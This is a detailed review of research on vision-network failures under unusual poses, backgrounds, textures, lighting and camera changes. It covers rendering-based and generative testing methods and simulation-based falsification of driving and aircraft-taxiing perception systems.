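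In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on milder variations, rotating 17 objects about one axis at a time and keeping their size fixed. Compared with poses within 10 degrees of upright, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5. The networks did worst when the object had turned by 90 degrees.

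Architecture and training objective made little difference, but the amount of training data did. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs ranked near the bottom. The best network, the large Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images, but a smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. The SWAG networks had 3.6 billion training images and still did not beat EfficientNet-L2, perhaps because their training did not include rotated or sheared copies of images. These results are consistent with distribution shift, since a larger collection is likely to contain more unusual views. Alcorn and colleagues also found signs that ImageNet lacks uncommon poses, and when they retrained a network on such poses, the gain barely extended to new objects of the same classes.

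Abbas and Deny checked which of the best network's errors a person would share. The network mistook a hammerhead shark for a different shark when its head was out of sight, as most people would, but it also mistook a bicycle for a unicycle and a tank for a shield, which most people would not. On videos filmed by people walking around real objects, the 38 networks' accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets showed almost no drop. Someone walking around a chair rarely films it from below, so those videos lack many of the views that a renderer can produce.

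Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 volunteers objects without a background and had them choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. In the timed trials, flickering noise replaced the picture after 40 or 150 milliseconds. Five vision networks and several multimodal models, which take both text and images as input, answered the same questions.

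| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

When allowed the time, people took two seconds on average and the unusual poses did not make them less accurate, so the pictures contained enough information for recognition. After a 40-millisecond glimpse, people did about as badly as the networks, which suggests that the brain needs further processing to make sense of an odd view. A standard vision network runs through a fixed sequence of steps and cannot spend longer on a hard picture.

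The selection of pictures made the networks look worse than they are. Nearly half of the unusual poses were included because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2%, hardly better than guessing, on the rest. People did equally well on both. So the networks tend to fail on the same views, and these failures have little to do with how hard a view is for a person. For example, all five mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds.

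Together, these two studies partly answer the objection. Some of Alcorn and colleagues' poses were surely unfair, and nobody has measured how well people would do on them. But networks also fail on poses that people recognise easily, though by 2024 at least one multimodal model no longer did.

### Backgrounds and textures

Pose failures look mostly like distribution shift. Experiments on backgrounds and textures come closer to testing reliance on spurious features, because both often correlate with the label in training photographs. Abbas and Deny tested whether networks use backgrounds by comparing images in which only the object was rotated with images in which the object and background were rotated together. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, so they were probably using it as evidence. The best networks did better when everything was rotated together, and only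 they improved when plain grey replaced the natural backgrounds. Apparently the mismatch between an upright scene and a tipped object misled them.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such experiments. A user supplies object models and surroundings, lists the properties to vary, and gets the accuracy for every combination. The case studies all use ResNet-18, a fairly small ImageNet network.

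One study tested a network on a coffee mug placed in 408 different surroundings. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in indoor and city scenes, although it should have done best indoors, where mugs are common, if it relied on typical context. The number of edges in the background explained the results better, since the network missed the mug more often in busier scenes. Some of its wrong labels named things that were not there, such as a traffic light on an empty pavement. A drop in accuracy on a new background is therefore poor evidence of a learned association between object and background, because clutter can cause the same drop.

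The tool also found failures that appear only when factors such as size and background change together. The network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene.

To test texture, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight everyday objects in seven animal skins, including zebra, leopard and crocodile. On pictures that the network had labelled correctly before, the new skin cut accuracy by 90–95%, and the wrong label usually matched the skin. The exception was the pitcher, which the network most often called a vase whatever its skin, possibly because vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that only their shape is a reliable guide.

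This result agrees with a well-known claim by Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of using pictures in which two kinds conflict. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained by newer methods kept 62%.

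The two results are compatible because a zebra skin on a mug adds strong evidence for a wrong answer, whereas smoothing the mug only removes some evidence for the right one. A network could depend very little on texture and still follow it when it clearly indicates an animal. Burgert and colleagues criticised the original test for spreading the misleading texture over the background too. That doesn't apply to 3DB, where the skin covers only the object. But 3DB is open to another of their criticisms, that the swap changes more than texture, because stripes and spots also add colours and small shapes. The 90–95% drop shows that a foreign surface can override an object's shape, but not that the network normally recognises mugs by their surface.

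### Coffee in the mug

The best example of a test for a spurious feature comes from Leclerc and colleagues, who began by colouring each part of a mug's surface by the network's accuracy when that part was in view. Accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so the network may have learned to use the coffee to recognise them.

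To find out, they varied the mixture of water, milk and coffee in the rendered mug while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The network gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. The direction of the changes also fitted the hypothesis, since the network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and its answers shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle" as other liquids replaced it.

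A failure rate alone does not show what causes the failures. Two networks could each mislabel half of all pictures of mugs seen from above, but for different reasons. The first fails at certain angles, whatever is in the mug. The second labels mugs of coffee correctly but mislabels mugs of water, which make up half of the test pictures. The first needs training pictures from more angles, and the second needs training pictures of mugs without coffee. Telling the two apart requires a comparison that changes only the liquid.

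The same logic can be used to test whether a network has learned to associate low sun with an empty road. A tester can render one scene with the sun high and again with the sun low, each time with and without a car. If poor light only makes the network less certain, low sun should cause it both to miss cars and to report cars that aren't there. If it has learned the association, low sun should only cause it to miss cars.

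Leclerc and colleagues' evidence has gaps. They inspected the training photographs but did not report how many of the mugs held coffee. The 20.7% figure is a worst-case measure because it counts only viewpoints where no mixture changed the label. A change of label is also not always a change from right to wrong. The network recognised the mug only 13.4% of the time even in a simple pose on a white background, and an uncertain label changes easily. The shift towards "coffee mug" when coffee is present is therefore better evidence than the instability of the labels. Retraining the network on mugs with varied contents would be an even stronger test.

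### Editing pictures with generative models

Rendering limits a tester to the objects and surroundings that somebody has modelled. Generative models can instead edit part of an existing picture, but the edit may also change the correct answer or make the picture so strange that a failure on it means little.

In an early study, *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele restricted their edits so that the original labels would still fit. Their system keeps an object's shape and pose and repaints its surface, using only blends of surfaces from real objects of the same class. A gradient search picks the blend that most confuses the detector YOLOv3. People agreed that the original label still fitted 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of unedited ones, though they found the edited objects less typical.

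Repainting one object per picture lowered the detector's mean average precision from 81.2 to 62.4. This standard score accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. Letting the search also move and resize the object lowered the score to 59.5. Some objects blended into the background. In one picture, the search turned a dog near real sheep white, and the detector labelled it a sheep.

Shetty and colleagues also attacked the same detector at pixel level, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and changes confined to one object's box. The score fell to 58.7, almost the same as for the repainted and moved objects. Using the same detector and measure for both attacks avoids most of the problems that make failure rates hard to compare. A search over plausible appearances can therefore do about as much damage as a standard pixel-level attack, but similar scores don't establish that the two attacks exploit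 the same weaknesses.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, used a newer editing model and organised the search around written requirements. An example is: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate. The first half is the precondition, which an edit must preserve. The second half is the behaviour under test. The method, SeFaR, works in rounds:

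1. An expert lists features that should make no difference to the requirement and arranges them in trees. "Vehicle in front", for instance, branches into type and colour, type branches into truck, bus and sedan, and an open slot leaves room for features that the expert did not think of.
2. An image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, changes one feature at a time. Its written instructions tell it to leave the rest of the scene alone.
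3. The network under test runs on each edited picture, and SeFaR keeps the pictures on which it breaks the requirement.
4. A vision-language model compares each of these pictures with its original and describes what changed. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and reports the commonest ones.
5. The next round tests those features separately and drops or postpones the ones that caused few failures.

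In this way SeFaR found that teal cars caused failures, although teal was not in the expert's tree.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a network that drives a simulated car in CARLA, a detector of traffic cones and pedestrians on an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in pictures of Mars. For each requirement, they took 100 pictures that the network handled correctly and made 10 edited versions of each picture for every feature. The starting pictures were original photographs in the Mars test and were produced by generative models in the other two.

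Mozumder and colleagues used other neural networks instead of people to check that the precondition still held. On average, 93.4% of edits passed. The lowest rates came from background edits in scenes with a green traffic light, where 84.3% passed, and only 71.4% of those that changed tree density. They examined some of the rejected images and judged that the checking network had been too strict.

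| What the network should do | Edit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Not steer left out of the leftmost lane | Whole background changes | 90.3% |
| | Lighting changes | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole changes | 26.7% |
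| | Lighting and pole both change | 51.3% |
| Accelerate at a green light on a clear road | Whole background changes | 63.7% |
| | Lighting changes | 19.2% |
| Detect a large rock on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong wind or sun glare | 0% |

The rates near 10% are hard to interpret, because they are not far above the share of edits that failed the precondition check. The rate for green is much too high to be explained by failed edits. Traces left by the editing model can't alone explain it either, since blue cars went through the same model and caused far fewer failures. The network may have learned to associate green with acceleration, because it must accelerate at green lights. That would be a spurious feature much like the coffee, but it is only a guess. Rendering green cars in CARLA and counting green objects in the training pictures would help to test it.

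The large background failures are more ambiguous because the driving network learned from CARLA's own images, and a wholly repainted street may look unlike any of them. Unfamiliar image style could therefore account for many of the errors. A useful control would be to have the editing model reproduce the original background and measure how often the network still fails.

Testers can't always infer the worst combination of features by testing each one alone. Abbas and Deny found that when an object is both rotated and resized, the probability of a correct answer can be predicted by multiplying the probabilities for each change alone. The same calculation gives a failure rate of 48% for lighting combined with the traffic-light pole, close to the observed 51.3%. For a green truck it gives 46%, but the observed rate was 25.5%, lower than for green vehicles in general.

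The overall result, that 16.3% of SeFaR's tests revealed a failure, also needs caution because Mozumder and colleagues had already excluded cases in which the first, broadest edits caused no failures. Those cases included background changes for four of the driving requirements, and counting them would lower the average.

### Tests of newer models

Recent tests suggest that strong models now have less trouble naming an object in an odd pose than reporting how an object is turned, relating two views of one scene, or controlling a robot after its camera has moved. A network that ignores pose can still name a bus, but it can't tell which way the bus faces.

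The image encoders in multimodal models often preserve information about orientation. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) recovered the orientation of pictures and objects from the outputs of such encoders with an average error below three degrees. The complete multimodal systems still failed at orientation tasks, so the paper places the problem somewhere after the encoder. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* after testing 21 multimodal models, and blamed poor alignment between the visual and language components.

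Fan and colleagues' scores also show how easily low accuracy can be mistaken for low robustness. GPT-4o named the right object, out of 90 classes, in only about 27–32% of pictures with varied position, size, orientation or context. Yet it scored at least 98 out of 100 for consistency across those variations. It was poor at the task in general, and the variations made little difference. Some different models have identical accuracy scores throughout the results, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

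*RotBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify how far a photograph had been rotated. Both models correctly identified rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees for only five of 50 photographs, and both got all three wrong for four. Stronger models have appeared since, so these numbers may be out of date.

Larger networks are not reliably better at representing pose. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested whether 31 pretrained vision networks produce similar internal features for views of an object from similar angles. On real photographs, a network with 21 million parameters did better than one with 1.1 billion. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found large differences between families of networks. DINOv3, which is trained on images alone, performed best on new viewpoints, while SigLIP2,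 which is trained to match images with text, did much worse.

The kind of training data seems to matter more. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested people and networks on picking the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9. VGGT, a network trained on several views of each scene to predict depth and camera position, scored 83.0. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage but learned from single images, scored 28.5. The result shows that a network can learn to recognise a shape from a new angle without special training on that object. It is not yet evidence that multi-view training would fix the errors Alcorn and colleagues found, because the task doesn't involve naming anything.

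Models also still rely on an object's usual appearance. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a November test built on pictures that contradict common sense, most models named an object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time. A model that answers "yellow" for a blue banana would be using the same kind of shortcut as a network that looks for coffee in a mug.

Moving the camera remains a serious problem for models that control robots. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven conditions, including light, background texture and camera viewpoint, for models that turn images and instructions into movements. Modest changes in conditions such as the viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that most vision-language models were substantially worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the example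 and the current scene came from different viewpoints. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (July 2026) presented a method for handling unseen camera positions, which raised the success rate of one recent robot model, GR00T N1.7, from 28.4% to 38.4%.

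## Experiments with no distribution shift and no spurious correlation

Training photographs probably contain few mugs without coffee or buses on their sides, which could explain why networks miss them. To rule out this explanation, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) built their own training set for *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*. They sampled camera positions and lighting evenly, did not associate any category with particular views, and searched for failures within the ranges used in training. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that scene failures come from spurious features or distribution shift.

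### An evenly sampled training set

The objects came from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models. Madan and colleagues took 40 models from each of 11 categories, including chairs, guitars and planes, and rendered each model 1,000 times. This produced 440,000 images, which they round to half a million.

Each scene contained one object, one camera and between one and four lights. Ten numbers described the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looked at, three for which way was up, and one for the field of view. Eleven numbers described each light's position, direction, size and colour. A random generator drew all of these from fixed ranges, in the same way for every category, so upside-down views were as common as upright ones. Every object had the same plain surface and the same background, so neither was correlated with the label.

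The test images came from the same procedure. One test set showed the training objects under new cameras and lights, and another showed ten new objects per category.

This design rules out a correlation between the label and any scene parameter, but the shapes themselves could still contain a misleading cue. For example, all 40 training guitars might share some detail that other guitars lack. Such cues can't explain much, because accuracy on new objects was at most eight percentage points lower than on the training objects.

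### How CMA-Search works

The search method, CMA-Search, uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs no gradients. For the camera it works like this:

1. Start from a scene that the network labels correctly, and centre a bell-shaped probability distribution on its camera parameters.
2. Draw a batch of nearby settings from that distribution, render each one and run the network on it.
3. If the network mislabels any of them, stop and return that scene.
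4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the network's confidence. Move the centre towards those that came closest to failure, and stretch the distribution in the directions that led there.
5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds.

The search must stay within the training ranges so that any failure case it finds could also have appeared in the training set. Madan and colleagues also tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer, but finding failures this way was difficult with so few parameters to adjust.

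The table gives results for four convolutional networks and three transformers (ViT and two versions of DeiT). The accuracies come from the first version of the study, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (2021), and the failure rates come from the later version.

| Network | Accuracy, training objects | Accuracy, new objects | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
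|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 70% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 70% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 74% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 72% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 59% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 86% | 55% |

For ResNet-18, the average failure required a change of 1.83% in the camera's position or 6.52% in the lighting. The two shift-invariant networks are designed to keep their predictions stable when an image shifts sideways, and they did so for 90% and 96% of images. Moving the camera still caused them to fail about half the time, so sensitivity to sideways shifts does not explain the failures either.

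Rendering is slow, so each failure rate comes from ten repeats of 20 starting images. The margin of error is roughly five to seven percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank networks with similar scores. In the 2021 version, the lighting figure for ResNet-18 was lower, at 33%.

A 1.83% change in camera position looks larger than it sounds. The camera could be up to eight units from the centre of the scene, so its positions span 16 units. If the percentage refers to that span, the average change is about 0.29 units, which would move a camera two units from the object about eight degrees around it. In the four examples that Madan and colleagues print, the camera moves between about 1 and 12 degrees around the object, and the point it looks at also changes. People would notice the larger of these changes but would hardly expect them to make a chair look like a table.

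### How much of this is ordinary error?

ResNet-18 mislabelled a quarter of the test images before any search for failures, so a search should find an error near almost any starting point. If errors were independent, ten new images would include at least one error 94% of the time. The observed rate of 71% is lower, presumably because a scene close to a correctly labelled one is also likely to be labelled correctly.

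The small distances are also less surprising than they seem. Suppose scenes have ten parameters and a network fails only when at least one of them lies in the outermost 1.4% at either end of its range. The network would still be wrong about a quarter of the time, and the average correctly labelled scene would be only about 4% of the range from a failure. Ford and colleagues similarly argued that frequent errors under random pixel noise imply that some error lies close by.

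The table fits this reading. Ranked from best to worst, the networks fall in almost the same order on accuracy as on camera failure rate. Pretraining is a partial exception because it lowered the failure rate from 71% to 58% while barely changing accuracy. Something besides ordinary accuracy must therefore matter, but accuracy seems to account for most of the pattern.

Some of the test images may also be hard for anyone. An object one unit wide, seen from eight units away with the widest field of view, fills only about a twentieth of the picture's width. Madan and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on these images, but they plotted where the errors fell and found no clear pattern. Upside-down views, for instance, were no worse than others. But each plot shows at most three parameters, so a weakness that depends on a combination, such as a distant camera with a wide view and a dim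 light, might not show up.

### Even sampling is not dense sampling

If we divide the range of each of the ten camera parameters in half, we get 1,024 combinations of halves. With 1,000 images per object, the training set has about one image of each object per combination, even before the lighting varies. The real coverage is somewhat better because some parameters have overlapping effects. Coverage is also worse at the edges, because a scene at the end of a range has training examples on only one side. With ten uniformly sampled parameters, 65% of scenes lie in the outermost 5% at either end of at least one range.

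A network may therefore have little basis for its predictions on scenes well inside its training ranges. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports a related effect, in which defences against pixel-level attacks work less well on test images far from the training data, even when the network classifies the unaltered images correctly and with confidence.

Madan and colleagues studied the effect of dimension in a simpler setting, using lists of numbers instead of pictures. In one class every number lay between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. They trained small networks and, apart from two cases with very little data, attacked only those with over 99% ordinary accuracy. CMA-Search still found failures inside the training ranges, so ordinary error does not explain them, at least for toy data. Networks began to resist the search only once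 the training set passed a critical size, which grew exponentially with the length of the list. Adding the failures to the training set did not get rid of them.

This may happen because the network gets no direct training on the part of the first class nearest to the second. With 20 numbers per list, that part is the corner where every number is close to 10. Only about one list in a trillion has all 20 numbers above 5, so a training set of 100,000 lists will contain none.

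### Where the boundary goes wrong

Madan and colleagues attribute the failures to the ground-truth boundary, the set of inputs at which the correct answer changes. In their account, a network learns this boundary from examples close to it. With more dimensions, the boundary has more places to pass through, and a random training example is less likely to fall near any one of them. The network's boundary then strays from the true one, and inputs it classifies correctly end up next to inputs it misclassifies.

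A rival explanation is that the failures come from training. Many decision boundaries fit the same training examples, and nothing in ordinary training steers the network toward one that is far from those examples. On this view, a network can fail on an input that is far from any input whose correct answer is in doubt.

The toy data seem to favour the rival explanation. A simple rule, whether the average of the numbers is above 15, separates the two classes perfectly with a wide gap on both sides, but the networks evidently learned neither this rule nor one as good. Madan and colleagues also took a network trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers that had resisted their search, and varied one source of randomness at a time: the search, the order of training, the sample of data and the initial weights. They concluded that, with enough data, robustness depends strongly on the initial weights.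 If the same examples can produce a robust network from some initial weights and a fragile one from others, scarce data near the true boundary can't be the whole cause.

The theory is even harder to apply to the rendered objects. A chair is still a chair from every camera position, so a search over camera positions never crosses a true boundary between object categories. The theory would have to mean that some views of a chair look nearly the same as views of a table. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is hard to define for images, and they did not measure how close the failures they found were to it.

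### A task with a known boundary

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, chose a task where they could measure that distance. Their network classified small pictures of curves by whether the curve crossed itself. A program drew each curve from 1,200 numbers and computed the correct answer, so they could generate as many labelled pictures as they liked and change a curve by changing its numbers. They trained the network on 66 million pictures, using each only once, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones.

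They then attacked the network in both ways. A gradient search over the parameters of the curve, with the correct answer recomputed after each change, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. A search over pixels lowered it to 12.86% with changes that were very hard to see.

Errors on ordinary test pictures were mostly hard cases, with about 53% lying very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of pictures in general. Failures found by searching over curves also tended to lie nearer the boundary than typical pictures, but not as near as the ordinary errors. Pixel-level failures occurred almost anywhere, including on curves with a large, obvious crossing. The ground-truth boundary theory therefore explains failures among possible curves fairly well, but explains pixel-level failures badly. Training with random pixel noise raised accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%, and the remaining failures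 also lay close to the true boundary.

Ordinary accuracy rose from 89.35% with about 33,000 training pictures to 97.95% with about 2 million. Madan and colleagues' training set is between those sizes, and their problem looks harder. Their networks might also have failed much less with a hundred times as many images, though nobody seems to have tried it. The curve results are also a reason to doubt how far the exponential growth in the toy data carries over to images, since 66 million pictures are a tiny fraction of the number of ways that 1,200 parameters can combine. Most of those combinations may not affect whether a curve crosses itself.

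The 94.8% figure is probably too favourable to the network. The gradient method found fewer failures when it was allowed to make larger changes to the curves. A perfect search would have found at least as many, because it could still make the small changes. The gradient method must therefore have missed some failures, and CMA-Search might have found more.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. It used generative models to approximate the set of realistic images in a dataset and found adversarial examples both inside and outside that set. Robustness to the examples inside the set was closely tied to ordinary accuracy on new images, and training on those examples improved that accuracy.

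### Follow-up work and the second claim

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the rendered-object experiment. Madan and colleagues themselves extended the experiment to ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates new views from a single picture. Slight changes of view caused a ResNet-18 or CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to misclassify a rifle as a flute and a tractor as a lawn mower. The researchers could not be sure that the new views belonged to the training distribution, so these examples lack the control that made the main experiment useful.

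Later studies search over lighting conditions for other purposes. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) uses the same algorithm, CMA-ES, to find lighting that misleads vision-language models. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026) looks for the one spotlight setting that most disrupts a robot across many attempts at its tasks. Both studies make it more plausible that light is a general weakness, but they were not designed to separate failures inside the training distribution from those outside it.

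Kindermans and Staats point out that the term "in-distribution" applies poorly to a single image, and that a collection of adversarial examples clearly comes from a different distribution than the training data, because its error rate is much higher. By that standard, CMA-Search creates a distribution shift, since it gathers scenes that random sampling would seldom bring together. The plain test results avoid this problem because nobody selected those images and they came from the same distribution as the training set. The networks still mislabelled 18–42% of them when the objects were familiar.

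The second claim, that scene failures come from spurious features or distribution shift, is therefore false as a general rule. Networks also fail because they have learned too little from balanced data that covered the right range. The experiment does not show what share of failures each cause produces in deployed systems, because real driving data is neither balanced nor uniform. A detector that misses cars in low sun despite a balanced training set may need many more pictures of the same kind, or a different training method.

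## Simulations of the whole vehicle or aircraft

Most of the experiments so far counted wrong answers about single pictures. In a moving vehicle, each answer affects the steering or braking, which changes the next picture, forming a closed loop. Errors can fade in this loop, as when a car misses an obstacle in one frame but detects it in the next, long before a collision. They can also build up, as when an aircraft misjudges its position slightly in every frame and drifts until the camera no longer shows the markings.

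### Which errors can cause a crash

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and must stay at least two metres from any obstacle. With hard braking it needs about 14 metres to stop, so it must start braking by the time a parked car is 16 metres ahead. If the network misses the parked car at 60 metres, the system still has about three seconds to detect it, but if the network still misses it at 16 metres, the moving car will come within two metres of it.

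Dreossi and colleagues used this difference to narrow the search for misclassifications in their emergency-braking study. Their method, compositional falsification, analyses the braking system and the network separately:

1. Simulate the car with perfect perception and note the situations in which it meets the requirement.
2. Simulate it again with perception that is always wrong, and note the situations in which it still meets the requirement.
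3. Keep the situations that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with wrong perception. This set is the "region of uncertainty".
4. Render pictures from that region only, spread evenly over the scene parameters, and run the real network on them.
5. Return each misclassification to the full simulation to check whether it breaks the requirement, then update the region and repeat.

The two simulations need only positions and speeds, not images. They exclude situations in which the car collides even with perfect perception, since a better network could not prevent the collision, and situations in which the car stays safe regardless of the network's output.

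In the search over pictures, Dreossi and colleagues varied the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness. It found the two misclassified cars described earlier, one far away and one close. Only the close one could break the two-metre requirement.

The method assumes that no pattern of errors is worse than being wrong all the time. That is reasonable for a system that only brakes, because never braking is the worst response to an obstacle. The assumption is less reliable for a system that steers, because errors that alternate between left and right can do more harm than a constant error.

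A network's accuracy on labelled pictures is also a poor guide to how the whole vehicle behaves. In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on the road and connected it to the brakes of a simulated car. The network reached 95% accuracy on test pictures, but the car still hit obstacles with certain positions, orientations and colours. This was the trial in which retraining only made the collisions slower. The retrained network scored about 92% on validation pictures, and the car braked earlier but still crashed.

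They also tried a training loss that penalises only confident errors. Accuracy on earlier failures rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 69% to 50%. The log loss stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, about what a network scores when it assigns each label a probability of 0.5. The gain therefore probably came from slightly favouring one label, not from recognising cows better.

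### A taxiing aircraft

Later work from the same group used two tools, Scenic and VerifAI. Scenic is a programming language for describing a distribution over scenes, such as "a car somewhere on this kerb, at any angle up to 90 degrees". The VerifAI toolkit samples scenes from a Scenic program or searches for harmful ones, runs each in a simulator, and scores the run against a written requirement. It stores the scene parameters of each failure in a table for analysis.

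Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the *VERIFAI* toolkit on a simulated car that had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was meant to change lanes once they were less than 15 metres away. Their search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

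The fullest study with these tools is *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020). It used the flight simulator X-Plane to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Boeing did not at first tell the testers at Berkeley which pictures it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

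Their Scenic program set six scene parameters:

| Scene parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance left or right of the centreline | Up to 8 m |
| Starting distance along the runway | Up to 2,000 m |
| Starting angle to the centreline | Up to 30° |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25–100% |

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start far from the centreline, Fremont and colleagues gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. They scored each run by its specification margin, which for this requirement works out as

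margin = 1.5 m − greatest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30

A run whose largest deviation is 1.1 metres has a margin of +0.4, and one whose largest deviation is 4 metres has a margin of −2.5. Papers in this field call this margin "robustness", although it is unrelated to resistance to pixel changes. The margin helps a search because it distinguishes a run that barely passes from one that passes easily.

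In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. These figures do not measure how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary use, because an aircraft seldom starts to taxi eight metres off centre and 30 degrees askew.

### Dim mornings, an intersection and a shadow

With only six scene parameters, Fremont and colleagues could look for causes by plotting the margin against each one. They found that TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim.

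The margin was similar along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where it fell to around −30 and the aircraft veered off. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under dark clouds. Brightness could not explain the poor results on clear afternoons, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When Fremont and colleagues compared pictures from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow, which was much fainter under clouds, entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon.

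To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They then ran the same scenes with shadows switched off in the simulator. The margin fluctuated strongly during the afternoon with shadows on, and the fluctuations disappeared with shadows off. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than any of the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

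Fremont and colleagues also repeated the failed runs with the true distance and angle in place of the network's estimates, to find which part of the system had caused the failures. Every run then met the requirement, so wrong estimates had caused all the failures. A more cautious controller might still have prevented some of them, for example by ignoring a sudden jump in the estimated position.

### What retraining fixed

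Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network. The versions in the first four rows of the table used the same number of pictures and the same training settings, so they differ mainly in the scenes their pictures show. The last three rows give results for the second network after further training with 20% more pictures.

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
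|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random sample, plus more random pictures | 85% | – |
| Random sample, plus pictures from a learned distribution of failures | 82% | – |
| Random sample, plus pictures of the intersection | 73% | – |

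The largest gain came from covering the whole range of conditions. With 4,000 runs, chance can move the middle column by about a percentage point, so the difference between 82% and 83% means little. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be due to chance.

Training on targeted pictures had mixed effects. The 86% network did much better near the intersection but worse than the previous two networks on the rest of the runway, probably because its training set had only a quarter as many pictures from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 metres. Further training an already trained network on only intersection pictures lowered its score from 82% to 73%. One untested explanation is that, with the markings hidden, the network could fit these pictures only by using other details, such as the surroundings, which made its estimates worse elsewhere.

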